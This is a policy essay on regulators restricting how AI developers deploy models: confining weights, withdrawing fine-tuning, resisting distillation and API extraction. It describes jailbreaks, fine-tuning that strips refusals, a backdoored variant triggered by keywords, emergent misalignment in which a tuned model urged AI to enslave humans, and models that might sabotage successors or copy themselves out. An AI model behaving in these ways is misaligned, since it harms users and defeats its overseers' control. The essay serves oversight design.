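# Restricting an AI developer's deployment and access as a sanction short of a halt

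## What narrowing a developer's deployment means

A narrowing order is an official order or request that limits how an AI developer offers a model, to whom, or with what functions, without stopping the model's development or all of its use. It falls between a regulator's warning letter and an order to switch the model off or stop training new ones. Many faults call for a response between those two. Suppose inspectors find that a model refuses questions about growing dangerous pathogens, but that customers can get it to answer by retraining it on a few dozen examples of their own. After a warning, customers could still do this while the developer worked on a repair. A halt would prevent it, but would also cut off the hospitals and software firms that rely on the model and have never retrained it. Suspending the retraining service for two months would deal with the fault with much less disruption.

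*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) describes a range from unrestricted deployment to no deployment, and suggests that an option in between will often be the right one. Rules have been slow to provide for these intermediate options. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) argues that company safety frameworks and the computing thresholds in EU law set out what developers must do as models grow more capable, but very little about who may access those capabilities.

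An AI regulator could borrow from the graduated sanctions used in American bank supervision. Under a 1991 rule called prompt corrective action, regulators sort banks into five categories by their capital and tighten the limits on them as that capital falls. The U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking § 1831o* gives the rule's purpose as resolving banks' problems at the least long-term loss to the deposit insurance fund.

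### How a model reaches its users

Training a model produces its weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. Whoever holds the weights can run the model and alter it. If the developer publishes them, anyone can download a copy. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) notes that such copies run on people's own machines, on rented cloud servers, or on platforms that specialise in hosting models. By default the developer sees none of this use, and it cannot recall the copies. Meta tried to limit who could have the weights of its LLaMA 1 model in March 2023, but they leaked.

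Most of the measures described below depend on the other arrangement, hosted access, in which the model stays on servers the developer controls and customers send it requests. Some customers use an app, typically a chatbot. Others use an API, a programming interface through which their own software sends text to the model and receives the answer. Businesses build products on the API and sell them, and cloud companies resell access from their own data centres, in some cases using their own copy of the weights. A pupil using a tutoring app may therefore be two companies away from the developer, which knows the reseller but not the pupil.

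Two optional features, fine-tuning and tool access, change what a hosted model can do. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on a customer's own examples. Tool access lets the model act through other software, such as a browser, a code runner or a company's internal systems. The developer's safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop the model from helping with harmful requests. These safeguards are fairly brittle. People get past them with jailbreaks, ways of wording or splitting up a request so that the model complies, and fine-tuning can remove a model's trained refusals altogether. A few dozen harmful examples are sometimes enough, according to *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' industry body.

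*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) lists three points at which a state could require official approval for AI: training, the release of weights, and API access. A narrowing order restricts the last two but not training.

### The deployment corrections

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a paper for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives the fullest list of ways to restrict a model already on the market. Its approach comes from cybersecurity, where firms plan for incidents in advance, and it sorts the options into five groups.

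| Group | What the developer can do |
|---|---|
| Users | Block particular people or groups, or shut out everyone who is not on an approved list |
| Frequency | Cap the number of prompts, of calls to other software, of end users, or of applications that run on the model |
| Capabilities and features | Shorten the text the model can handle at once, reset sessions, withdraw fine-tuning, filter outputs, try to train out a dangerous skill, limit how far the model acts on its own |
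| Uses | Forbid high-stakes applications, offer only specialised versions, limit tool access |
| Shutdown | Pull the model from the market, cut the power, destroy the model, or bar its return until an independent review |

The first four rows are narrowings, and the last is what a narrowing is meant to avoid. The sorting is a little loose. A ceiling on end users sits with the rate limits because it holds down volume whoever the users are, while an approved list may admit just as few people but lets the developer pick them with care. Tool limits sit under uses but could as easily go under features. The loose sorting doesn't matter much in practice, since O'Brien and colleagues meant developers to mix the options. For example, a developer might let outside auditors fine-tune the full model while everyone else can use it but not fine-tune it.

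One of their invented scenarios combines a usage limit with exemptions for approved customers. A company raises the number of prompts per hour that customers may send. The old limit had stalled home-made agents (programs that call the model over and over to pursue a goal) a few minutes into each hour, but now they can keep running. Somebody uses them to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except customers it had already approved, such as emergency services, and lifts it some months later after tracing the culprits. A second scenario shows that restricting access to approved customers depends on those customers' own security. Attackers are getting past a model's filters faster than the company can patch them. The company considers keeping the service open only to approved customers, but it withdraws the model entirely because the attackers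 could break into those customers' accounts.

The case for these intermediate steps is that a shutdown does the most damage to people who have done nothing wrong. It breaks the products they have built, and in some industries an outage could lead to deaths. O'Brien and colleagues also expected customers' dependence on models to deepen as more of them used models for more sensitive work, making developers even less willing to pull a model. But their scheme assumes hosted access, and they considered the restrictions largely unenforceable for models with published weights.

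### What changes when a regulator gives the order

The scheme was advice for developers acting voluntarily, which is still common. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published policies on severe risks. A developer restricting its own product can see the usage logs, and it can tighten a limit one day and loosen it the next week. But it also has good reasons not to restrict the product at all. Customers may switch to a competitor during the restriction and not come back, and a cautious firm can lose business to a careless one that had the same fault and didn't disclose it.

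An official order removes part of that problem. The developer no longer has to accept the loss voluntarily, and it can show the order to customers whose software has stopped working. If the regulator puts the same limit on every developer with the same fault, caution is no longer a competitive disadvantage. An order against only one developer leaves that disadvantage in place, because rivals can take its business.

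Unlike the developer, the regulator does not hold the logs. To address this, GovAI's *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* proposes supervision like that used in banking, in which officials can routinely read internal documents and interview staff, and can require changes when they see something worrying. An order also has to specify what an engineer would settle by judgment, including which versions of the model it covers and what evidence will end it. An order addressed to the developer may not bind a cloud company that has its own copy of the weights. O'Brien and colleagues left several of these matters open, including what a developer should have to show before it restores a feature and whether regulators can oblige developers to keep control over access.

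### Five channels of risk

Whether a restriction helps depends on how the harm would come about. Five channels cover most cases, and a single fault can cause harm through more than one of them.

*Misuse by a few determined users* is the channel in the pathogen example. They make very few requests, but the possible harm is very large. The risk depends mainly on who has access and how well the safeguards hold against someone who is trying hard to evade them. The Frontier Model Forum notes that such users can break a harmful task into innocent-looking steps, or spread it over several accounts, to get past an automated filter.

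*Diffuse harm that grows with use* is nearly the opposite. No single conversation does much damage, but millions of them add up, as with misleading health advice or mass-produced political falsehoods. Limits on volume are clearly relevant here, and O'Brien and colleagues suggested slowing a model's output to slow the production of misinformation. They said they did not know whether deployment corrections would work against gradual social effects, which may never produce an incident that anyone can respond to.

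*Loss of control over copies* covers weights that the developer has released or that someone has stolen. It also covers distillation, the training of one model on another model's outputs, which lets a competitor reproduce some of a hosted model's abilities without access to its weights. Timing matters more in this channel than in any other, because an order to stop releasing weights does not affect copies already in circulation.

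*Harm from a model acting through tools* arises when the model takes an action, such as deleting a database or sending money, at a user's request or through its own error. The usual precautions are to run the model in a sealed-off environment with little network access, or to require a person's approval before it runs code. The Frontier Model Forum considers such limits especially relevant to models that behave in ways nobody intended, since the limits still work when other safeguards have failed.

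*Harm arising from internal use* happens inside the developer, which uses its own models for research and coding, often before the public sees them. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, observes that internal systems tend to be the most capable versions and are among the least governed, because most product regulation applies only once a product is released. The forum essay *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* suggests, for example, that a model could undermine the safety of its successor or copy itself out of the company's control. Limiting the developer's customers does not address these risks. For much the same reason, the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, argued for regulating a developer's activities as a whole, including its handling of secret algorithms and its defences against sabotage by staff, rather than only the properties of its models.

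### Marginal risk

A restriction can close the right channel and still achieve little if people can get the same help elsewhere. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what people can already do with other available models and tools. If a chatbot writes convincing scam emails but several free models with published weights write them equally well, its marginal risk is close to zero, and an order that stops it from writing them delays scammers by an afternoon while they switch to another model. If no other model could write such emails, the same order would deprive scammers of a useful tool.

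Kapoor and colleagues brought the concept of marginal risk to the debate about open models, with web search as one baseline. They found that most studies of misuse had not made the comparison properly, so the size of the marginal risk was unknown in many areas.

Microsoft's safety framework, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes it, counts the uplift a model gives over currently available tools, including open-weight models. That is a sensible way to predict what a restriction will achieve. As a standard for what to tolerate, it creates what *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls a slippery slope, in which each dangerous release raises the baseline and makes a slightly worse model look acceptable. The objection seems right, but a regulator can meet most of it by using marginal risk to choose between restrictions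 and a fixed standard to judge the fault itself. The regulator should also expect an order to become less effective over time, since open models may catch up with the capability that prompted it.

### Protecting the public and pressing the developer

A developer restricts its own model to stop a harm. A regulator may do so for the same reason, but it may also want to put enough pressure on the developer that it fixes the fault and takes more care in future. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* argues that without this leverage, supervisors would be well-informed spectators. The essay draws on the work of the legal scholar Peter Wills, who would give supervisors the power to prohibit, delay, modify or undo a deployment.

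An order can protect the public while putting little pressure on the developer. In the pathogen case, withdrawing fine-tuning protects the public because retraining was the only way around the refusals. But if fine-tuning brings in one per cent of the developer's revenue, the developer can leave it switched off for a year and keep its engineers on the next model. A freeze on new customers, by contrast, would badly hurt a fast-growing company but do nothing about a would-be poisoner who already has an account.

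A restriction can protect the public and put pressure on the developer to different degrees, because the two effects depend on different facts. Protection depends on whether the restriction closes the channel through which the fault causes harm, and on marginal risk. Pressure depends on how much of the developer's income or growth comes from what is restricted, and on whether fixing the fault will restore it. When customers move to a rival, the pressure increases, but the public may be worse off if the rival's safeguards are weaker.

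When a limit should end also depends on its purpose. A protective limit should last until the fault is gone, however helpful the developer has been. A limit meant as pressure has to lift promptly once the developer complies, or the developer has no reason to comply. Relying on pressure is also risky because developers control much of what regulators see. Mehta warns that firms may conceal their progress if they expect it to bring stricter controls, and a firm that expects punishment for a fault has the same motive to hide it. Where the law allows, it is probably cleaner to design the narrowing for protection and apply pressure separately, through a fine or a deadline after which the restrictions expand.

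## Keeping a model on the developer's own servers

The most basic order restricting deployment limits a model to hosted access. The developer may continue to sell access to the model but must keep the weights on servers it controls.

The mildest form of the order only forbids the developer from posting the weights for public download. A stricter version also forbids giving copies to particular customers, such as a bank or a defence ministry that wants to run the model inside its own network. Private copies spread less easily than public ones, but they can still leak, as LLaMA 1's weights did after Meta shared them with researchers.

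An order can go further and stop cloud companies from hosting the model. If a cloud company holds its own copy, a filter that the developer installs on its own machines doesn't affect that copy. O'Brien and colleagues advised developers to take particular care with partners who have the weights. However, a ban would cut off some businesses that buy models only through their cloud supplier. A regulator could instead allow cloud hosting on condition that the cloud company applies each restriction at the same time as the developer.

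The strictest form covers what the servers send back. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and before each one it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Some APIs have given customers some of these probabilities, which they use to estimate the model's confidence. The probabilities also reveal information about the weights, so an order may require the developer to withhold them.

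### Structured access

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) explained the reasoning for this kind of restriction. AI developers were then debating whether to publish a model's weights, its code, or only a description of the method. Shevlane thought they should instead ask how to arrange people's access to the technology. Weights are information that people can copy and pass on, but they are also a tool when run on a suitable computer. A developer can therefore let people use a model in limited ways without giving them its weights.

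Publishing only part of a model doesn't let a developer allow good uses while blocking bad ones. Microsoft researchers worried about offensive replies from their chatbot DialoGPT, so they released the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. This blocked good and bad uses alike, but users could find a substitute for the missing code online and have the complete chatbot.

Shevlane's scheme has two sets of controls. *Use controls* govern who may use a model, for what purpose and with which functions. *Modification and reproduction controls* stop users from altering the model, or building their own version of it, to escape the use controls. In an early example, approved customers reached OpenAI's GPT-3 through a web page or an API, and anyone building a product on it had to meet OpenAI's safety standards.

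Most other orders that narrow deployment work only if the model stays on the developer's own servers. A filter is a program that reads requests and answers as they pass through the developer's server, and someone running a private copy can leave it out. To ban a user, the developer needs an account it can close, and to cap use, it needs to see and count the requests. Refusals trained into a model remain in copies of its weights, but whoever holds the weights can often train them out. Even that may be unnecessary. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute tested DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, on hacking tasks. The model occasionally refused, and the testers got past most of the refusals by asking again.

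### Acting before publication

Such an order has to come before publication, because nobody can recall published weights. A later order can still stop the developer from publishing the next version or hosting the current one, but it does not affect copies people have already downloaded. Shevlane thought this especially serious because a model's harms are hard to forecast and may depend on later developments, such as new tools that people combine with it.

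There can be very little time to act before a developer publishes a model's weights. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, opened hosted access to its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Between those dates, the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model's hacking ability and published the results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting attacks. It performed well below the best closed models, reaching step 17 on average in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, against 28.5 for the strongest American models.

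A regulator with power over Moonshot would have had four days to weigh those findings, which is probably too little time for a contested decision. A better rule would require developers to give notice before publishing weights and to keep the model on their own servers while an investigation is open. An investigation that found nothing would delay the release by some weeks, but a regulator can't undo the release of a dangerous model.

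### What confinement leaves open

Confinement works well against the removal of safeguards from copies, because nobody can retrain weights they do not have. It also lets the developer repair safeguards that turn out to be weak. By contrast, the weights of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI (known abroad as Z.ai), are public. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic was comparing a competitor's model with its own, so the contrast deserves some caution. Part of it also reflects how little effort Zhipu had put into safeguards, but Zhipu can no longer fix the copies people already have.

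People can still jailbreak a hosted model, or weaken its refusals if the API offers fine-tuning. One company's leaked weights can make it easier to attack another company's model in these ways. O'Brien and colleagues describe a hypothetical company whose filters were failing while attackers used a rival's leaked model to devise jailbreaks.

Keeping a model on the developer's own servers does not prevent harm spread across many users, since a hosted chatbot gives the same misleading health advice as a downloaded one. A hosted model with tool access can also delete a customer's database, and the developer can still use the model internally. Keeping the weights away from customers and cloud companies leaves fewer places to steal them from, but one breach is enough, and the developer's servers are the obvious target. An order against publishing the weights therefore needs to come with security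 requirements.

### Recovering part of a model through its API

An outsider can sometimes work out part of a model from its answers, without breaking into the developer's servers. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) did this to OpenAI's commercial models, using a method that exploits a model's last layer.

Most of a language model turns the prompt, p, into a list of h numbers, written g(p). The last layer is a table of numbers, W, with one row for every token in the vocabulary. Multiplying the two gives a score for each possible next token:

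scores = W × g(p)

The model then converts the scores into probabilities. A vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens, while h is typically a few thousand, so each list of scores is very long but contains only h numbers' worth of independent information. If an attacker collects lists for many random prompts, every list after the first h will be a combination of earlier ones. Counting the independent lists therefore reveals h, the width of the model. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model used as a check, the count stopped at 2,048, the correct width. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique for breaking up tables of numbers, then recovers W, apart from an unknown h-by-h transformation.

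Commercial APIs did not return the full list of scores. OpenAI's API reported probabilities for only a few of the likeliest tokens, but it also let customers raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose. The researchers could raise the scores of different tokens in turn, so that each appeared in the results, and then rebuild the whole list. They recovered the entire last layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. For the larger GPT-3.5 Turbo, they recovered only the layer's width and estimated that recovering the whole layer would cost less than $2,000.

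The last layer is a small part of a model, and nobody could run GPT-3.5 with it alone, so the attack stole far too little of the weights to worry a regulator. But it showed that an API's design can leak parts of the model behind it, and that developers can close such a leak without shutting down the service. Carlini and colleagues told the companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to make the attack harder. A narrowing order could require the same sort of change, though this would make the API less useful to customers who had been using the probabilities honestly.

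### Distillation

A competitor that can buy enough of a model's answers may not need the weights, because it can train its own model on those answers, a technique called distillation. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of gathering more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The accounts averaged roughly 700 exchanges each, which a busy software engineer could easily reach.

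Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers. The resellers spread the traffic over Anthropic's API and third-party clouds, and opened a new account whenever Anthropic banned one. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

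The campaigns targeted a model whose weights Anthropic had not published. Because Anthropic hosted the model, it had the records it needed to spot the campaigns, mainly by noticing similar prompts repeated across hundreds of accounts. Identity checks would make replacement accounts harder to open. A developer can also withhold the outputs that are most useful for training. DeepSeek prompted Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, and Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning in a similar way. But the developer still has to give customers the answers they pay for, and competitors can train on those too.

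On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued an advisory naming the three companies Anthropic had accused, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai. According to Caixin Global (2026), the agencies alleged that the six had extracted billions of tokens from leading American models since at least late 2024. The advisory, as quoted by CyberScoop, called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. China rejected the claims the next day, the Associated Press (2026) reported.

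Anthropic and the White House object to distillation when it is unauthorized and concealed, not to the technique itself. Anthropic describes distillation as widely used and legitimate, and AI companies routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, praising "legitimate" distillation while condemning large-scale covert copying. An order requiring a developer to detect and cut off disguised bulk collection would therefore be easier to defend than one requiring it to prevent all distillation, which would be too broad.

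How much competitors gain from distillation is less clear. In an April memorandum, Kratsios said the copies do not match the originals' full abilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the question, says the three companies' rapid advances depend in significant part on abilities extracted from American models. If distillation matters that much, tighter control of APIs would noticeably lengthen the lead of closed models, but otherwise rivals would catch up nearly as fast without distilling.

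### How long the benefit lasts

Other developers publish weights, so confining one model only delays public access to a model as good. The lag between closed and open-weight models roughly indicates how long that delay lasts.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took each major open-weight model's score on a combined index and found the first day a publicly available closed model had matched it. Epoch AI, a research group, made a similar comparison for every day from January to late May 2026, counting an open model as level with a closed one unless the closed one was significantly better. The British institute measured hacking ability separately, as did Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* for Epoch AI.

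| Measurement | Ability | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months on average, or 6 if the open model must score strictly higher |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025 |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 93 days, or 177 for the best American model |

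On these figures, keeping a leading closed model on its developer's servers delays the point at which people can download an equally capable model by three or four months for general ability, and by four to seven for hacking. The real delay may be a little longer. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them to public tests, and that closed developers do not always release their best models. The lag grew slightly on Epoch AI's general measure, but the British institute found it shrinking for hacking.

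A delay of a few months can be useful if someone takes advantage of it. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build complete cyberattacks on its own, and gave it only to selected defenders of important software. They used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. About five months after the announcement, Fasano and colleagues judged that GLM-5.3, which anyone could download, had similarly strong abilities. In a test listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 studied security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users, and turned them into working attacks on six releases at roughly $1,000 each.

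These lags apply to the leading developers, most of which did not intend to publish their best weights anyway. For a company that does publish, the benefit of confining its model depends on how it compares with the best other open model, and can be close to zero. Amazon released the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December 2026, with a score of 323 on the index Raschka used. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337, had been available for download since 4 November. An American order confining Ergo would have done very little to limit access to general ability, though it might still have made sense if Ergo had a particular dangerous skill that Kimi lacked.

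The regulator should also subtract any time that has already passed. If a closed model has been on sale for two months when the order arrives, a four-month lag leaves about two months of benefit. The regulator could reasonably review a confinement order about every three months against the open models then available, and lift it once publication would add little risk.

### The case for open weights

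Confinement also deprives people who have done nothing wrong of models they could run themselves. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a Māori broadcaster that builds speech models for a language with no commercial market, and East African farmers who diagnose cassava disease on phones with no signal. Mozilla argues that such users need to own their models and could not have rented them. Open weights also put pressure on prices. By Mozilla's count, the best open model trailed the closed leader by three points on a capability index at 60 per cent of the price. In August 2026, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models, had open weights.

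UK AISI adds that users can run an open model without sending data back to its maker, and that no supplier can change or discontinue it. Some safety research, including part of the institute's own, also needs access to the weights. A hospital can rely on an open model because its supplier cannot withdraw it, but this also creates a problem for regulators, since nobody can withdraw the model from a criminal either.

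Supporters of open release say it helps security on balance. Hugging Face, the largest host of open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions. A critic in the same article calls that overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. The critic's point seems stronger when an ability is new and defenders haven't had time to repair their systems, and weaker a year later.

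Shevlane took seriously the complaint that structured access concentrates power in AI companies, and answered that governments or other outside bodies could decide who gets access. Developers could also let researchers run tests on a private model without giving them its weights. That would serve many researchers, although anyone who wanted to alter the weights freely would still need the company's permission.

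The best reply to the general case for openness is that a narrowing order restricts much less than a ban, because it applies to one model with a known fault and does not affect other open models. The speech and crop models in Mozilla's examples are far from the frontier. The developer can also still compete on price by selling cheap hosted access. The order most harms those who cannot use a hosted model, such as a clinic that is not allowed to send patient records to an outside company. For them, a regulator could let the developer supply an earlier version without the fault.

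## Withdrawing fine-tuning

Confinement doesn't stop customers from weakening a model's safeguards through the developer's fine-tuning service. A regulator can order the developer to withdraw that service without restricting ordinary use of the model.

### From uploaded examples to a custom model

In supervised fine-tuning, the usual form, a customer uploads a file of prompts, each paired with the answer the model should give. Developers then run automated filters over the file and reject it if too much of it looks harmful, according to *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025). If the file passes, the developer adjusts the model's weights to bring its answers closer to the customer's, which is how Google Cloud describes its own service. Many services leave the original weights unchanged and train an adapter, a small set of extra numbers that runs alongside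 them. The developer may test the resulting variant, and then serves it to that customer alone at a private address.

Reinforcement fine-tuning uses a scoring rule instead of sample answers. Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* describes a version in which the model tries many answers to each prompt, the customer's rule scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A developer screening such a job has no sample answers to read, so it has to work out what the scoring rule would reward. That may be reason enough for a regulator to suspend reinforcement fine-tuning while still allowing fine-tuning on sample answers.

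An order can close the fine-tuning service to everyone or only to customers the developer has not vetted, and it can apply to a single model. It can also cover variants already in use. In the pathogen example, where customers had retrained a model to answer questions it should refuse, an order that stopped only new training would leave each of them with a working variant.

OpenAI is closing its own fine-tuning service in stages, and an order could follow a similar timetable. On 7 May 2026, OpenAI stopped accepting training jobs from organisations that had never run one. On 2 July it stopped accepting them from organisations that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days, and from 6 January 2027 no customer will be able to start a new job. Existing tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base model, which for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 happens on 14 January. A regulator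 dealing with deliberate misuse would probably want to reverse this sequence and withdraw suspect tuned models first.

### How little training it takes

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiment that made fine-tuning a safety concern. The researchers tested two models before and after fine-tuning on 330 harmful requests covering 11 kinds of prohibited use. The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service, and Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat. GPT-4 graded the answers, and the table gives the share of requests whose answers received the most harmful grade.

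| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% to 88.8% | 0.3% to 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% to 91.8% | 0.3% to 80.0% |
| 10 examples with no toxic content, written to weaken refusals | 0% to 87.3% | 0% to 68.2% |
| Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions | 5.5% to 31.8% | 0.3% to 16.1% |
| Dolly, another such set | 4.5% to 23.9% | 0.6% to 12.1% |

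Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on the ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20, and OpenAI's screening did not stop it. The last two rows are in some ways more worrying, because nobody was trying to weaken the safeguards. Qi and colleagues imagine a company that fine-tunes a model into a chatbot for high-school students, trusts the original safeguards, and never finds out that training on its own harmless data has weakened them.

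Withdrawing fine-tuning therefore reduces two separate risks. A few people may deliberately remove safeguards and hide their intent, and honest customers may damage safeguards by accident. Accidental damage is milder in each case but could affect many more products. Some of the lighter measures discussed later work far better against accidents than against attackers.

OpenAI has since replaced these models, and its screening has presumably improved, but the problem has persisted. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) reproduced eight attacks from the literature through OpenAI's service, using models as recent as GPT-4.1, and all eight got past the existing defences.

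### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour unrelated to the training data. Jan Betley and colleagues first reported this effect, which they called emergent misalignment, in 2025 and published it in *Nature* the following January. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), they trained GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks whose solutions contained security holes. The tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. It also gave hostile or dangerous answers to about 20 per cent of a chosen set of unrelated questions, while the original model gave none. When asked for philosophical thoughts, the tuned model suggested that AI should enslave humans.

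Later work makes the effect look real but patchy. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets known to cause it. They tested the results with 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, discrimination and sycophancy, and left out items on the subject of the training data. They scored each change as a share of the room a model had left to get worse:

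shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A model that goes from misbehaving 20 per cent of the time to 60 per cent therefore has a shift of 0.5. Across the datasets, Ministral-3-14B shifted by an average of 0.565 and Llama-3.3-70B by 0.306, while four other models averaged about 0.2. The two newest models barely shifted, Gemma-4-31B by 0.079 and Qwen3.8-27B by 0.001.

This evidence does not establish that newer models are immune. Domingues and colleagues suspect that their training method didn't reach much of Qwen3.8, which has an unusual design. Gemma 4's average shift was low, but its shift in deception was 0.425. However, deception was already common in all the models before training. The researchers trained each combination only once and tested no closed models, which are the ones an order would cover.

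The original method, training on insecure code, also transferred poorly. Averaged over the eight models, the rate of misaligned answers to the eight questions that Betley's team had used rounded to zero. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) likewise found the effect more brittle than earlier work implied. Training on a few good examples seemed to correct a misaligned model almost at once, but this depended largely on the length of the answers in the training data. When the lengths were evened out, the models could be pushed back and forth between good and bad behaviour.

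Emergent misalignment gives a regulator reason to test a particular model's variants, but only a weak reason to withdraw fine-tuning everywhere. Domingues and colleagues trained matched versions on the same prompts with good answers, and the behavior of these versions hardly changed. That is mildly reassuring about honest customers, although a company's real data will be less carefully chosen.

### What the leading developers offer

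Withdrawing fine-tuning only does something if the developer offers it, and the leading developers mostly don't offer it for their strongest models.

According to *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026), the largest OpenAI model that customers could fine-tune through the company's public service in June 2026 was GPT-4.1, from April 2025. OpenAI is about to retire it. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud, lists GPT-5 in *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, but by invitation only.

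Anthropic has offered even less fine-tuning. In late 2024, AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* described Amazon's cloud as the only fully managed service for tuning Claude models. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists only one Claude model, Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from March 2024, and only in a single region. AWS's *Claude 3 Haiku* records that the model reached the end of its life in that region on 10 September 2026, which appears to leave customers with no Claude model to tune there.

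Google is the exception, though only partly. It made supervised fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash generally available on 20 November 2026. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* for that month also announce several Gemini 4 models, including Carbon, which Google calls its frontier model for complex work. The notes do not mention fine-tuning for any of the Gemini 4 models.

An order against OpenAI or Anthropic would therefore do almost nothing today to hurt the company or protect the public. Open-weight models are only a few months behind, so somebody who wants a capable model without refusals has little reason to use GPT-4.1. They don't even need to change supplier, because Microsoft offers fine-tuning of open models such as Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B on the same platform as OpenAI's. An order against Google would have more effect, because Gemini 3.8 Flash is a current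 model with paying customers.

The order also does not address jailbreaks or harm that a model does through tools. Withdrawing fine-tuning therefore makes sense when inspectors find that fine-tuning is the weak point, but not as a general response to poor safeguards.

An order restricting future fine-tuning is easier to justify. Developers could start tuning their strongest models for customers at any time, and if one did, its competitors would be under pressure to follow. An order could require a developer with a known fault to get approval before it extends fine-tuning to a more capable model. It should also cover invitation-only arrangements, since a public list of supported models may not show what a large customer has negotiated.

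### Screening, testing and vetting

A regulator can often let the developer keep offering fine-tuning under certain conditions. The mildest condition is better screening of the training data. When Qi and colleagues ran their 100 harmful examples through OpenAI's general moderation tool, it flagged only 17 of the instructions and 21 of the answers. GPT-4, acting as a judge, flagged every example. But neither tool flagged any of the ten examples written to look innocent, so a better filter stops only careless attackers. Screening also requires the developer to read what may be confidential business data.

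The developer could instead mix its own safety examples into every customer's training file. Adding 100 of them to the 100 harmful examples cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers from 91.8 to 23.0 per cent. This took very little effort, but the rate was still far above the model's original 1.8 per cent. With the ordinary Alpaca data, safety examples cut the rate from 31.8 to about 20 per cent.

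Testing each variant before it is deployed catches damage that screening misses, unless someone has hidden it. Qi and colleagues built a variant that misbehaved only when a prompt contained certain words. It gave harmful answers to 4.2 per cent of requests in an ordinary test and 63.3 per cent when the prompts included those words.

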